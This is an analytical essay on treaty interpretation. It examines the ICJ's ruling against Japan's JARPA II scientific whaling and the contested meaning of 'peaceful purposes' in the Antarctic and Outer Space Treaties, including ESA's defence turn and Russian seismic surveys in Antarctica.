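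Norway, Iceland and Japan all ended their research catches within about a year of returning to commercial whaling. Norway had objected to the moratorium but paused its commercial hunt after 1987. It resumed the hunt in 1993 and made its last research catch in 1994. Iceland, which had left the IWC and later rejoined with a reservation to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 2006 and made its last research catch in 2007. Japan made the same switch in 2019.

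This pattern suggests that the permits partly substituted for commercial whaling. The research could still have been real, because scientists can also study whales that commercial crews kill. But if those whales give scientists what they need, the research did not require a separate hunt.

### Japan's first Antarctic programme

Japan objected to the moratorium but withdrew its objection in 1986. Australia told the court that Japan did so under pressure, including the prospect of American trade sanctions. The moratorium came into force for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan began a research programme called JARPA.

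Japan's original plan was to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. It dropped the sperm whales and reduced the minke sample to 300, then raised it to 400, plus or minus 10%, from 1995–96. In each of the first two seasons under the higher target, it killed 440, the top of the range. Over 18 seasons it killed more than 6,700.

JARPA's scientists wanted to estimate the size of the minke population and its natural mortality rate, the chance that a whale will die of natural causes in a given year. The IWC used such information to set catch limits at the time. In 1994 it agreed on a new method that, according to Australia, did not need this information. Japan disagreed, and said that in 2010 the Scientific Committee had accepted a mortality estimate based on JARPA's data. The court did not settle this argument because Australia was challenging only the second programme.

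There is evidence that Japan turned to scientific whaling partly to keep its whaling going. In 1983 an official described the aim as ensuring "that our whaling can continue in some form or another". The next year a government-commissioned study group recommended scientific whaling as a way to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean.

Japan replied that Australia had taken these statements out of context. Supporters of the moratorium had argued that data on whale stocks were inadequate, and the moratorium's text called for a scientific review by 1990. Japan's answer is fair, because a country that wanted the ban lifted had a good reason to do real research.

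The programme was also a poor replacement for the old industry. Japan killed 1,941 minke whales in the Antarctic in its last commercial season there and 273 in the first research season, about a seventh as many. The permits still kept a fleet working and some meat on the market.

Clapham and colleagues, who served on the Scientific Committee, thought the resulting science was very poor. For example, Japanese researchers had reported that humpback whales were increasing by up to 18.1% a year and fin whales by 29.8%. The committee put the highest plausible rate for humpbacks at 10.6%, with similar limits for fin whales. These critics were not neutral, and one, Nicolas Gales, later testified for Australia. But their objection to these figures does not depend on anyone's view of whaling, because a population cannot grow faster than its females can give birth.

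### The second programme

Japan submitted its plan for a second programme, JARPA II, in March 2005 and began work that November. The Scientific Committee did not complete its final review of the first programme until December 2006. Sixty-three of its scientists refused to review the new plan because they wanted to assess the old results first.

JARPA II had four aims: monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem, modelling competition among whale species, tracking how whale stocks were distributed, and improving the management of minke whales. The yearly targets were 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The programme had no end date.

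The actual catches looked very different:

| Season | Minke | Fin | Humpback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 856 | 10 | 0 |
| 2006–07 | 508 | 3 | 0 |
| 2007–08 | 551 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008–09 | 680 | 1 | 0 |
| 2009–10 | 507 | 1 | 0 |
| 2010–11 | 171 | 2 | 0 |
| 2011–12 | 266 | 1 | 0 |
| 2012–13 | 103 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013–14 | 251 | 0 | 0 |

These are the IWC's numbers, which include whales that crews killed but failed to land, so a few are slightly higher than the court's.

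Japan spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair. It caught few fin whales partly because its main ship could not haul such large animals aboard. It blamed the low minke catches on a fire on that ship and on sabotage by the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, whose activists had rammed Japanese vessels and thrown bottles of acid at them. Australia argued that Japan was catching less because people were buying less whale meat. The court thought sabotage might explain part of the shortfall, but noted that catches had already fallen well below target before the incidents Japan cited.

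### How the court reached its decision

Australia sued Japan in 2010, and New Zealand intervened. The judges first had to decide whether they could review a permit, given that Article VIII lets a government set the conditions it thinks fit. They held that they could, because although a government may choose the conditions, whether the killing is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

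The court then set a two-part test. The programme had to involve scientific research, and the killing had to be "for purposes of" that research. The judges would decide the second part by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They expected the government that issued the permit to explain its decision.

Australia proposed four requirements for scientific research: a defined question, suitable methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. It also argued that researchers should kill whales only if no other method would work. The judges thought these requirements described good research rather than what the treaty meant by the term, and declined to offer their own definition. They also refused to treat the IWC's resolutions against lethal research as binding interpretations of Article VIII, because Japan had not supported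 many of them. But Japan still had a duty to give such recommendations due regard.

JARPA II passed the first part of the test fairly easily. Its aims fell within categories that the IWC's guidelines recognised, and scientific staff collected and analysed data systematically. For instance, its ships followed planned routes and took two whales at random from any school they met near the route. The International Court of Justice concluded that these activities could "broadly be characterized as scientific research".

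The judges also declined to look into officials' motives. Governments often have several reasons for a policy, so a wish to keep whalers employed would not make a permit unlawful. Selling the meat would not do so either. But neither could justify killing more whales than the research needed.

For the second part of the test, the judges weighed seven factors:

| Factor | What the court found |
|---|---|
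| Use of lethal methods | Necessary for some data, but Japan had not studied whether other methods could replace part of the killing |
| Scale of the killing | About twice the previous minke target, plus two more species, for largely similar aims |
| Method of choosing sample sizes | Little explanation of the choices that led to 850 minke whales |
| Targets compared with catches | A large gap, which led to no change in the aims or targets |
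| Time frame | No end date, although intermediate targets would have been more appropriate |
| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's aims |
| Work with other researchers | Less than a study of the Antarctic ecosystem should have involved |

When a judge asked Japan what analysis it had done of non-lethal methods, it cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997 summarising a disagreement within the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished 2007 paper, written two years after JARPA II began, which called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research.

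Choosing the number of whales involves some statistics. Suppose scientists measure the age at which whales mature and fit a straight line to the yearly averages. Roughly, the number they need each year is:

whales per year = constant ÷ (yearly change to be detected² × number of years³)

Doubling a study's length from six years to 12 cuts the yearly sample it needs to about an eighth, for example from 850 whales to a little over 100. Japan's calculations covered several measurements and would give different figures, but they also produced larger samples for shorter periods.

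Japan set a research period of six years for minke whales and 12 for fin and humpback whales, although it wanted to model competition among all three. It gave changing reasons for the six-year period, which its own expert witness, Lars Walløe, called "arbitrary". The judges did not find six years unreasonable in itself. They were more troubled that Japan rarely explained in its plan why it aimed to detect one rate of change rather than another, when its choices kept leading to a sample of about 850 minke whales. This supported Australia's claim that Japan had picked the total first. The targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to produce useful results by Japan's own calculations.

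The low catches hurt Japan's case. Japan said the research could still succeed with fewer minke whales if it ran longer or accepted less precise answers, but that made it hard to see why the target had to be 850. Japan also said it could study humpbacks and fin whales without killing them, which weakened its claim that the model required killing these species.

By the time of the judgment, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II. One of the two peer-reviewed papers used data from seven of these whales, and the other used data from two. Japan argued that it was too early to judge the results, and the judges accepted that the main findings would come after the six-year and 12-year study periods. But the first six years had already ended, and the judges still considered the output limited.

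The judges also quoted the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency, who had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". He added that people prized the meat for its flavour as sashimi. The judges used his remarks to reject Japan's argument that research whaling differs from commercial whaling because it also takes species with little market value. They did not treat the remarks as proof of a hidden motive.

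The court found that the evidence as a whole, rather than any single factor, did not show that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its aims. The permits therefore fell outside Article VIII, and Japan had breached the moratorium. By killing fin whales, Japan had also breached a ban on factory ships and the rules of a whale sanctuary in the Southern Ocean. The court ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. It did not forbid future permits for other research, but it expected Japan to take account of the judgment when considering them.

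### The dissenters and other critics

The four dissenters were Hisashi Owada of Japan, Ronny Abraham of France, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco and Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia. Without Owada and Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had appointed for the case, the vote would have been eleven to three.

Owada argued that the convention leaves the decision to the government that issues the permit, and that a court should presume that the government acted in good faith. He thought the majority had used a test from outside the treaty to second-guess scientists. Abraham also thought the majority gave too little weight to good faith. Yusuf would have relied on the convention's own rules and left defects in a research plan to the Scientific Committee.

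The objection about the source of the test is weakened by the fact that Japan agreed, near the end of the hearings, that the question was whether its decision was "objectively reasonable". A test of good faith alone would have left the exemption with almost no limit, because outsiders can rarely prove what a government intended. The Scientific Committee could not have corrected the plan, since its comments are not binding.

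Bennouna's objection is harder to answer. The moratorium covers killing "for commercial purposes", but the majority found that JARPA II breached it without deciding whether the programme was commercial. Under the majority's reasoning, the moratorium covers all whaling except whaling that meets Article VIII and subsistence hunting by indigenous people. Sincere scientists with a badly designed study could therefore violate a ban on commercial whaling. The majority replied that any other reading would leave some whaling under no rules. Its reading is a sensible way to make the treaty work, but it stretches the meaning of "commercial".

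Legal scholars have also questioned the line between the two halves of the test. The judges said they were not assessing the merit of the science, yet they examined sample sizes, study periods and published papers. Deciding whether 850 whales is a reasonable number is difficult without making a scientific judgment. The court partly avoided this problem by relying on points that witnesses for both sides accepted, such as the lack of explanation for the sample sizes. Its task would have been harder if Japan's plan had been clearer.

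A related worry is that a state could pass the test by improving its paperwork. Anastasia Telesetsky, Donald Anton and Timo Koivurova asked in the title of a 2014 article whether the decision meant "giving up the spear or refining the scientific design", and Japan soon chose to refine the design.

### The redesigned programme

Japan said it would comply and killed no whales in the Antarctic in 2014–15. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) called for the court's reasoning to guide decisions on future permits and affirmed the Scientific Committee's role in reviewing them.

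In November 2014 Japan proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, under which it would kill 333 minke whales a year for 12 years, but no fin or humpback whales. Japan explained its sample size more fully, set intermediate targets and included more non-lethal work, which addressed many of the court's criticisms. But an expert panel convened by the IWC found in 2015 that Japan had not demonstrated the need to kill whales for its aims. Japan did some further analysis and sent its fleet south that December.

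The judgment led Japan to set a new target that it could defend, 61% lower than the old one, and then to meet it. Actual catches fell much less. Japan killed between 333 and 335 whales in each of the next four seasons, down from an average of about 430 minke whales a season under JARPA II but a third more than the 251 it had killed in 2013–14, the last season before the new programme.

In October 2015, before the fleet sailed, Japan stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on living marine resources, or about their conservation, management or exploitation. Australia could no longer bring a similar case against the new programme without Japan's consent. The change was lawful, since states choose whether to accept this jurisdiction, but the court was the only body that had been able to stop a permit.

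The International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted another resolution in 2016, on improving the review of research permits. The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* reported that countries would now need the IWC's approval for research whaling, but noted that the IWC had no enforcement powers. Such resolutions are recommendations, and Article VIII still lets each government decide whether to issue permits.

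Japan was also killing whales for research in the North Pacific, which Australia's case did not cover. The International Whaling Commission had asked Japan in the 1990s not to issue permits for minke whales there. Japan's North Pacific catch fell from 224 in 2013 to 153 in 2016, then doubled to 306 in 2018. That October, a committee of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, found that Japan had broken the treaty's rules by landing sei whale meat from this programme for mainly commercial purposes. The committee focused on what became of the meat, which the court had treated as only one consideration among several.

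### Japan's departure

In September 2018 Japan asked the IWC to allow some commercial whaling again. Members rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. They also adopted a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer a necessary economic activity and that lethal research was unnecessary.

Japan had few other options within the convention. Lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority. Norway could hunt commercially because it had kept its objection to the moratorium, but Japan had withdrawn its own in 1986. In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the convention. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and its commercial whalers went to sea the next day.

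They now hunt only in Japan's territorial waters and exclusive economic zone. A country outside the convention cannot use Article VIII, and Japan gave up Antarctic whaling when it left. Its total catch fell as well:

| Year | Research catch | Commercial catch |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 640 | 0 |
| 2019 | 79 | 256 |
| 2020 | 0 | 307 |
| 2021 | 0 | 303 |
| 2022 | 0 | 270 |

The 2018 figure includes the Antarctic season that ended in early 2019. Japan killed fewer than half as many whales in 2022 as in its last full year of research whaling, although it was no longer bound by the IWC's limits. It added fin whales to its commercial hunt in 2024.

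The low catches support the suspicion of Clapham and colleagues, who wrote in 2007 that the Japanese public had lost its taste for whale meat and that the industry would probably collapse if it depended on the market. They thought Japan was defending a wider interest in access to the world's fisheries, because it feared that conceding on whales would weaken its position elsewhere. If they were right, the research exemption had been sustaining a hunt that was too expensive to run as an ordinary business but useful to the government.

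The IWC has kept the moratorium, and its members reaffirmed their support for it at their 2024 meeting in Lima. Species Unite's *Commercial whaling continues in three countries, 40 years after ban* reports that Japan, Norway and Iceland still allow commercial whaling. The IWC's catch list, which runs to 2022, contains no research catch by any country after Japan's in 2019.

### Whether the ruling narrowed the exemption

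The judgment narrowed Article VIII in law without any change to its text. Before 2014, a government could argue that a permit was valid because it had issued it. Now it must be able to show why the research needs the number of whales it plans to kill, and it cannot increase that number to pay for the work.

It is less clear that the judgment caused Japan to leave the International Whaling Commission. Japan continued research whaling for more than four years afterwards, and the 2018 vote was a more immediate reason to leave. But the court had made the exemption less useful as a long-term substitute for commercial whaling, and the CITES finding then threatened the sale of sei whale meat. Once Japan could no longer expect the moratorium to be lifted or the exemption to be easy to use, it had much less reason to remain a member.

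JARPA II also fits the definition of cover, because Japan used a scientific purpose to justify a hunt that the court found to be forbidden. Japan hid very little, though. It announced its targets, reported its catches and sent its plan to the Scientific Committee. Members of the IWC had argued about research whaling for more than 20 years before Australia went to court. They had most of the relevant facts throughout, but they lacked someone with the authority to decide whether those facts justified the permits.

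## "Peaceful purposes" in the Antarctic and Outer Space Treaties

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does the same for the Moon and other celestial bodies. "Peaceful" is even vaguer than "scientific research", the phrase on which Australia's case against Japan's whaling in Antarctic waters depended. Governments still agree that "peaceful" rules out military measures in Antarctica, but most now take it to allow military activity short of aggression in space.

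### The wording of the two treaties

Under Article I of the Antarctic Treaty, states may use Antarctica "for peaceful purposes only". The article bans "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It still lets states use military personnel and equipment for science or any other peaceful purpose. The US Air National Guard, for instance, flies supplies to American research stations. Article V bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica, including peaceful ones of the kind that engineers were then planning elsewhere.

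The first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The second applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states must use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there but, like the Antarctic Treaty, lets soldiers do scientific work.

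The peaceful-purposes rule does not apply to the space between celestial bodies, where satellites orbit. A state may therefore put a spy satellite in orbit, or a satellite armed with a conventional weapon. The treaty also does not ban nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, because they never enter orbit.

| | Antarctica | Moon and other celestial bodies | Earth orbit |
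|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Named bans | All military measures; nuclear explosions | Bases, weapons tests, manoeuvres; weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Inspection | Any station, at any time | Any station, with notice and on a reciprocal basis | None |

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives the right to inspect to the consultative parties, which are the twelve founding states and others that do substantial research in Antarctica. Each party may appoint its own nationals as observers, who have free access to every station and its equipment. Unlike a state that requests a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a consultative party does not need to suspect a breach, and no council can vote to stop the visit.

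Neither treaty defines "peaceful". Bin Cheng, a professor of air and space law in London, argued in *The Legal Status of Outer Space and Relevant Issues* (1983) that an object's military character depends on its use, not its owner. He borrowed an example from a 1924 ruling about war damages. In September 1914, the military governor of Paris used the city's taxis to carry troops towards the advancing German army. The taxis became military equipment for that journey and civilian vehicles again when their owners got them back. By the same logic, an army tractor that hauls ice cores in Antarctica is being used for a peaceful purpose.

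### How "peaceful" came to mean "non-aggressive" in space

The United States proposed in 1957 that countries use space only for peaceful purposes, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal the next year. A 1958 American law declared that space activities "should be devoted to peaceful purposes" for the benefit of mankind. It gave civilian work to a new agency, NASA, but left weapons and military operations in space to the Department of Defense.

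In September 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly whether space would be "preserved for peaceful use" or become part of the arms race (quoted in Ferreira-Snyman, 2015, *Selected Legal Challenges Relating to the Military Use of Outer Space*). He cited the Antarctic Treaty as a model. A month earlier, an American spy satellite had returned its first film of Soviet territory. The US Navy was testing Transit, a satellite system that would help submarines armed with nuclear missiles determine their position.

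The United States therefore needed a meaning of "peaceful" that fitted what it was already doing. At the UN in December 1962, Senator Albert Gore Sr. defined peaceful purposes as "non-aggressive and beneficial". He said a space activity should be judged by whether it complied with the UN Charter and other law, not by whether it was military.

The Soviet Union argued that "peaceful" meant non-military. In 1962 it proposed a declaration condemning the use of satellites to spy on other countries. It dropped this demand in 1963, by which time it had its own spy satellites. The UN declaration on space that year did not require states to use space only for peaceful purposes, as War on the Rocks points out. When some delegations tried to demilitarise all of space in the 1967 treaty, both superpowers refused.

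By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were using spy satellites to check each other's compliance with limits on nuclear missiles, and they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The best practical argument for the American position is that a ban on all military satellites would have removed the main means of verifying arms control. Such a ban would also have been hard to apply to the later Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military built to guide its forces and which now also guides ambulances.

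### Whether practice can settle the meaning

Cheng called the American reading needless, wrong and potentially harmful. It was needless because the treaty does not limit orbit to peaceful uses, so the United States could have said that its spy satellites were military and lawful.

Cheng thought the "non-aggressive" reading of "peaceful" was wrong for the Moon, where the peaceful-purposes rule does apply. The UN Charter already forbids aggression, and Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies the Charter to all of space. If "peaceful" meant only "non-aggressive", the rule for the Moon would add nothing. Drafters sometimes repeat a rule for emphasis, but it would be odd to repeat this one for the Moon and leave out orbit, where aggression was much more likely. Cheng also pointed to the Antarctic Treaty, whose similar wording plainly treats "peaceful" as the opposite of "military".

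His third concern was about other agreements. Countries that sell nuclear materials usually require the buyer to use them for peaceful purposes. If "peaceful" meant "non-aggressive", a buyer could make a bomb and call it defensive. India had argued in 1974 that its nuclear explosion was for civilian work, but the American definition would have let it make the easier argument that the explosion was non-aggressive.

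Supporters of the American reading appeal to the parties' later practice, which interpreters must take into account under the general law of treaties if it shows that the parties agreed on a meaning. The United States had described its military satellites as peaceful for decades, and other governments had not protested. Cheng answered that they had nothing to protest about, because a state that breaks no rule may describe its conduct however it likes, and that their silence did not mean they accepted the description.

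Cheng's answer is convincing for orbit, but the evidence from state practice has become stronger since he wrote. China and India have openly adopted the non-aggressive reading, which is better evidence of agreement than silence. According to the International Institute of Space Law's *Peaceful Purposes*, legal scholars remain divided over whether the phrase means only "non-aggressive" or must add something to the general law on the use of force.

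State practice still cannot settle what "peaceful purposes" means on the Moon, because nobody has carried out openly military activities there. The treaty's explicit bans would apply under either reading, so no state could lawfully build a military base. The readings would conflict over activities the treaty does not name, such as using a lunar telescope to track other countries' satellites for an air force. Cheng would call this unlawful, while a government that followed Gore's definition could defend it.

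### The space station and the European Space Agency

The same disagreement arose over the International Space Station. In the 1980s the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of doing military research on board, which worried the European, Japanese and Canadian partners. The current agreement, from 1998, describes a civil station "for peaceful purposes" and lets the partner that provides a module decide whether a proposed use of that module is peaceful. The United States could therefore approve an experiment in its own laboratory that Europe would not allow in the European one.

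The European Space Agency (ESA) has a stricter-sounding rule. Article II of its 1975 convention commits it to promoting cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, the convention doesn't list forbidden military activities. Klimburg-Witjes, a researcher at the University of Vienna, argues that this vagueness gives ESA a lot of room to support its members' military work.

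For much of its history, ESA presented itself as a purely civilian agency, but it helped develop Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, which includes an encrypted service that armed forces can use. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer interviewed in Parsonson's *What does "exclusively peaceful" really mean?*, says that ESA avoided security and defence in its early years but has accepted some such work for at least the last 20 years. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it reports that ESA disavowed any link to defence for its first 50 years.

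Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American support led the members to go further. In June 2025 the ESA council cleared the way for a programme called European Resilience from Space, and ministers approved money for it in Bremen that November. The programme will initially support a network of satellites that can photograph the same place often and in detail, along with navigation and secure communications. Breaking Defense puts the plan at €1.35 billion over three years, or about 6% of the €22.3 billion that members committed to ESA as a whole.

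ESA (2025) called the ministers' mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" a historic change. The mandate's wording closely follows Gore's in 1962. At its press conference, ESA quoted a resolution adopted by the ministers that describes the agency as equipped to develop space technologies and systems "for security and defence". In February 2026 the agency opened a directorate to work in line with its members' defence priorities.

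The members did not amend the convention. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, said before the meeting that no amendment was necessary because the members had discussed "peaceful purposes" at length and interpreted it to include defence. He said the best proof was that they had asked him to propose a programme, according to Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*.

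ESA told Parsonson that it and its members had "consistently" read the phrase as forbidding only aggressive activities. That is hard to square with its shift from avoiding defence to calling its defence mandate historic, which is a clear example of drift. ESA's legal case is stronger than its historical one, because the members wrote the convention, and if they all agree on what it means, nobody else has much standing to object.

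The change also affects ESA's spending. Members pledged about €167 million for the observation part of the new programme, more than the €100 million ESA had requested. They pledged just over €2.9 billion for human and robotic exploration, less than the €3.7 billion requested. Parsonson worries that funding will be harder to get for missions with no military use, and that an enemy may treat ESA's ground stations as targets. The amount for exploration was still slightly more than in the previous three years, so the shortfall may have other causes.

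### Oil, gas and the research exception in Antarctica

Antarctica has no military equivalent of the Bremen decision. The more serious dispute there concerns minerals. In 1988 the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. The members replaced it with the Protocol on Environmental Protection (the Madrid Protocol), signed in 1991 and in force since 1998. Its Article 7 bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research".

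The ban has no end date. Until 2048, all the consultative parties must agree to lift it. After that, any of them can call a conference to review the protocol, but the ban would stay in place until binding rules on mining were in force.

Article 7 therefore contains a permitted-purpose clause for science, but the protocol defines neither "scientific research" nor "prospecting". The abandoned 1988 convention defined prospecting as work to identify "areas of mineral resource potential for possible exploration and development".

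Scientific research in Antarctica can be hard to distinguish from oil prospecting because a geologist and an oil company would often collect the same data. A survey ship tows airguns that release bursts of compressed air. The sound travels into the seabed, bounces off boundaries between layers of rock and returns to microphones behind the ship. Surveyors use the echo times to map the depth of the layers. The map can show how Antarctica broke away from Africa and where oil might have collected.

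The Russian ship Akademik Alexander Karpinsky, owned by the state geological company Rosgeo, has carried out such surveys for decades. According to the South African newspaper Daily Maverick's *Russia’s Antarctic ‘prospecting’ links via SA warrant deeper scrutiny* (2024), Rosgeo had made at least six trips since 2011 to an area of the Weddell Sea that Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim. The ship also worked farther east, in the Riiser-Larsen Sea, where Rosgeo announced 4,400 km of new survey lines in 2020. S&P Global reported that the stated purpose was to assess the area's oil and gas potential.

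#### What Russia and its critics argue

Rosgeo says that all its work in Antarctica is scientific. It told the Daily Maverick that oil and gas are a natural part of the geology and that "it would be illogical to exclude them from consideration" (Byline Times, 2024). In May 2024 it issued a statement that cited Article 7 and said its aims were to study Antarctica's origin, structure and sediments (Coleman, 2024).

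The surveys include real science. In August 2025 a team led by Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute used data the Karpinsky collected in 1994 to study an undersea plateau. It concluded that the plateau's southern part was volcanic and not a piece of a lost continent.

But Russian documents describe another aim. Walters (2025), in *Westminster moves to counter Russian ‘mining’ in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe*, quotes reports by the Rosgeo subsidiary that does the work. In its report for 2017, the subsidiary says its studies of Antarctic geology and minerals "are of a geopolitical nature" and help guarantee Russia a full part in any future development of those minerals. Its report for 2022 cites an August 2020 government decree under which the research should provide information for assessing Antarctica's mineral potential.

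Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, told Walters that this was "manifestly mineral prospecting". Klaus Dodds, a professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, told the British parliament more cautiously that people could construe the data collection as prospecting. He also set out Russia's view that state-funded research need not lead to mining. South Africa, whose port of Cape Town the ship has often used, regards the surveys as permitted research, according to the Daily Maverick.

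The British government did not find a breach either. Jane Rumble, head of polar affairs at the Foreign Office, told a parliamentary hearing in May 2024 that there was no evidence of one (Environmental Audit Committee's *The UK and the Antarctic Environment* (2024)). She said that extracting minerals would need different equipment, and that Russia had assured the treaty's annual meeting "on multiple occasions" that this was a science programme. Walters searched the treaty's database and found only one such assurance, from 2002. However, Russia joined the other parties in reaffirming the mining ban in 2023.

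Rumble's point about equipment shows that Russia is not mining, but Russia could still be prospecting, which needs only the survey equipment the ship already has. In June 2025 the parliamentary committee concluded that the surveys' nature and intent "cast doubt on compliance" with the ban. Its press release, reproduced in Battle Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2025), was worded more cautiously and presented the allegations as unproven.

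Some of the public alarm rests on a misunderstanding. British newspapers reported that Russia had found 511 billion barrels of oil. The figure comes from a February 2020 statement in which Rosgeo estimated "potential hydrocarbon resources" at about 70 billion tonnes. Coleman notes that the work behind this estimate was mainly on the Indian Ocean side of Antarctica, not in the Weddell Sea. Adrian Hartley, a geologist at the University of Aberdeen, doubted that a seismic survey alone could have found an oil field, since confirming one requires drilling.

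John Kingston of the US Geological Survey produced a much lower estimate in 1992. He thought about 19 billion barrels might be recoverable from all of Antarctica under normal conditions, and only 6 billion from fields large enough to be worth developing there. His study also helps Russia's case in one respect, because nobody treated an American government scientist's estimate of Antarctica's oil as a breach. Interest in minerals therefore cannot by itself turn research into prospecting.

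Russia itself has described the surveys as gathering information to secure a share in future development, which closely fits the 1988 definition of prospecting. That definition is good evidence of what the same governments meant in 1991. The surveys most likely serve both research and prospecting, which would mean that Russia has used the research exception to cover some prospecting. Nobody has shown that it has drilled for oil or gas, so the ban on mining itself has held.

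#### How someone could decide

Openness is probably the most useful test, because an oil company would want to keep its data to itself. The Antarctic Treaty requires states to share scientific results as far as feasible, and its members set up a library for seismic data in 1991. Researchers are supposed to deposit their data there within four years and make it freely available after eight. Rosgeo's subsidiary stopped publishing regular expedition reports after protests in Cape Town, according to Walters, and the British committee called for it to disclose its data in full. Rumble acknowledged, however, that the treaty lets states interpret how soon they must share.

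The inspection system gives little help. Article VII lets observers board ships only where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica, so a vessel that sails from Cape Town, surveys the open sea and returns may never be open to inspection. In June 2026 the Daily Maverick reported evidence that the Karpinsky had hidden its location (carried by allAfrica as *Hold My Vodka*, 2026). After the paper sent questions to Rosgeo, the ship appeared to move at 97 knots (180 km an hour). No survey ship can travel that fast, so the reported positions must have been wrong. This does not prove prospecting, because the United States had sanctioned the ship in February 2024, and sanctions are another reason to hide a ship's location.

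A tribunal could settle the question, because the protocol lets one party take a dispute about Article 7 to binding settlement without the other's consent if a year of consultation fails. The judges could ask, as judges did in the case on Japan's whaling, whether the surveys' design was reasonable for their scientific aims. No government has brought a case. The treaty's annual meeting decides by consensus, so Russia can block any criticism of itself there. The 2026 meeting, in Hiroshima, was dominated by Russia's detention of a Ukrainian marine biologist. The dispute divided the parties between the Global North and Global South, according to Walters (2026), in *Hiroshima to Hazyview diplomacy cracks*.

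### Satellite antennas and new stations

A satellite in polar orbit circles the Earth about 14 times a day and passes near both poles each time. An antenna in Antarctica can therefore contact it on most orbits, while one near the equator may get only a few chances a day. This makes Antarctica a very good place to download satellite images, whether scientific ones of sea ice or military ones of warships.

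China announced in 2023 that it would build a ground station for ocean-observing satellites at Zhongshan, one of its Antarctic bases. It opened its fifth Antarctic base, Qinling, in February 2024. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, warned that Qinling's position could help China collect signals from Australia and New Zealand. China says the base complies with the treaty and is for science.

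Western countries have similar equipment. Norway downloads satellite data at its Troll station, which also hosts a Galileo receiver. Russia and China have receivers in Antarctica for their own navigation systems. All three navigation systems serve both civilians and armed forces, so a ban on any equipment with a military use would affect European stations as well as Chinese ones.

Governments have inspected one another's Antarctic stations since 1963. None of their published reports appears to record a breach of the ban on military measures. The reports more often describe poor fuel storage, badly handled waste or stations that do little research. American inspectors visited China's Qinling station in 2020, while it was still under construction.

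British officials gave a similar account in 2024. Asked whether Russian and Chinese bases were purely scientific, Rumble and the minister for polar regions, David Rutley, said they had seen no evidence to the contrary. Rumble said China's five stations were all operating and open to inspection, and its scientific output was growing quickly. She said Russia had at least six or seven stations, some of them not operational. It definitely ran at least two and possibly three, and its output was low and steady. Rutley said some countries maintained stations with negligible scientific results.

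A station that does little science may serve a political purpose rather than a military one. Several governments have territorial claims in Antarctica, and doing research there earns a country a vote in decisions made under the treaty. The committee's chair, James Gray, asked whether British science was "just a cover" for geopolitics. Britain was spending about £95 million a year in Antarctica, of which only about £35 million went directly on science. Rutley replied that the science was valuable in its own right, but agreed that the British Antarctic Survey had a dual role.

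These inspections are good evidence that nobody has built a barracks or a missile site, which would be hard to hide from visitors. They are much weaker evidence about how antennas are used. An inspector can see a dish and ask which satellites it serves, but cannot trace how the data is used after it leaves Antarctica.

### Why the word held better in Antarctica

Military value explains most of the difference. In the 1960s satellites gave each superpower its best view of the other's missiles, and no base in Antarctica could offer anything comparable. Both governments lost little by giving up military activity on the continent, but they refused to give it up in orbit. The states that owned spy satellites made sure the peaceful-purposes rule never applied to them, so it is misleading to say that the rule failed there.

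Earlier military activity also mattered, though less than it might seem. Military satellites were already flying when negotiators began work on the Outer Space Treaty, but armed forces had also been active in Antarctica before its treaty. The US Navy sent 13 ships and about 4,700 people there in 1946–47, partly to train for polar warfare, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. Governments were willing to stop military activity in Antarctica because it gained them little, and the 1959 treaty made it even less useful by putting territorial claims on hold.

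The Antarctic Treaty's bans on specific activities helped keep the meaning of "peaceful" fixed. The European Space Agency's phrase "exclusively peaceful" is as strict as the treaty's wording, but the agency's members could reinterpret it when they wanted defence satellites. A government could not reinterpret the Antarctic Treaty to allow a naval exercise, even one that threatened nobody, because the treaty explicitly forbids military manoeuvres.

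Inspection's contribution is harder to judge. It probably made the treaty easier to sign in 1959, when the United States and the Soviet Union had no other agreed way to look inside each other's installations. But the similar ban on the Moon has also held, even though its inspection rights are weaker and nobody has used them, because no state has yet had much military reason to break it. States now have more military reason to break the Antarctic ban, as satellites make polar ground stations more useful to armed forces, and those stations are the part of the system that inspectors are least able to judge.

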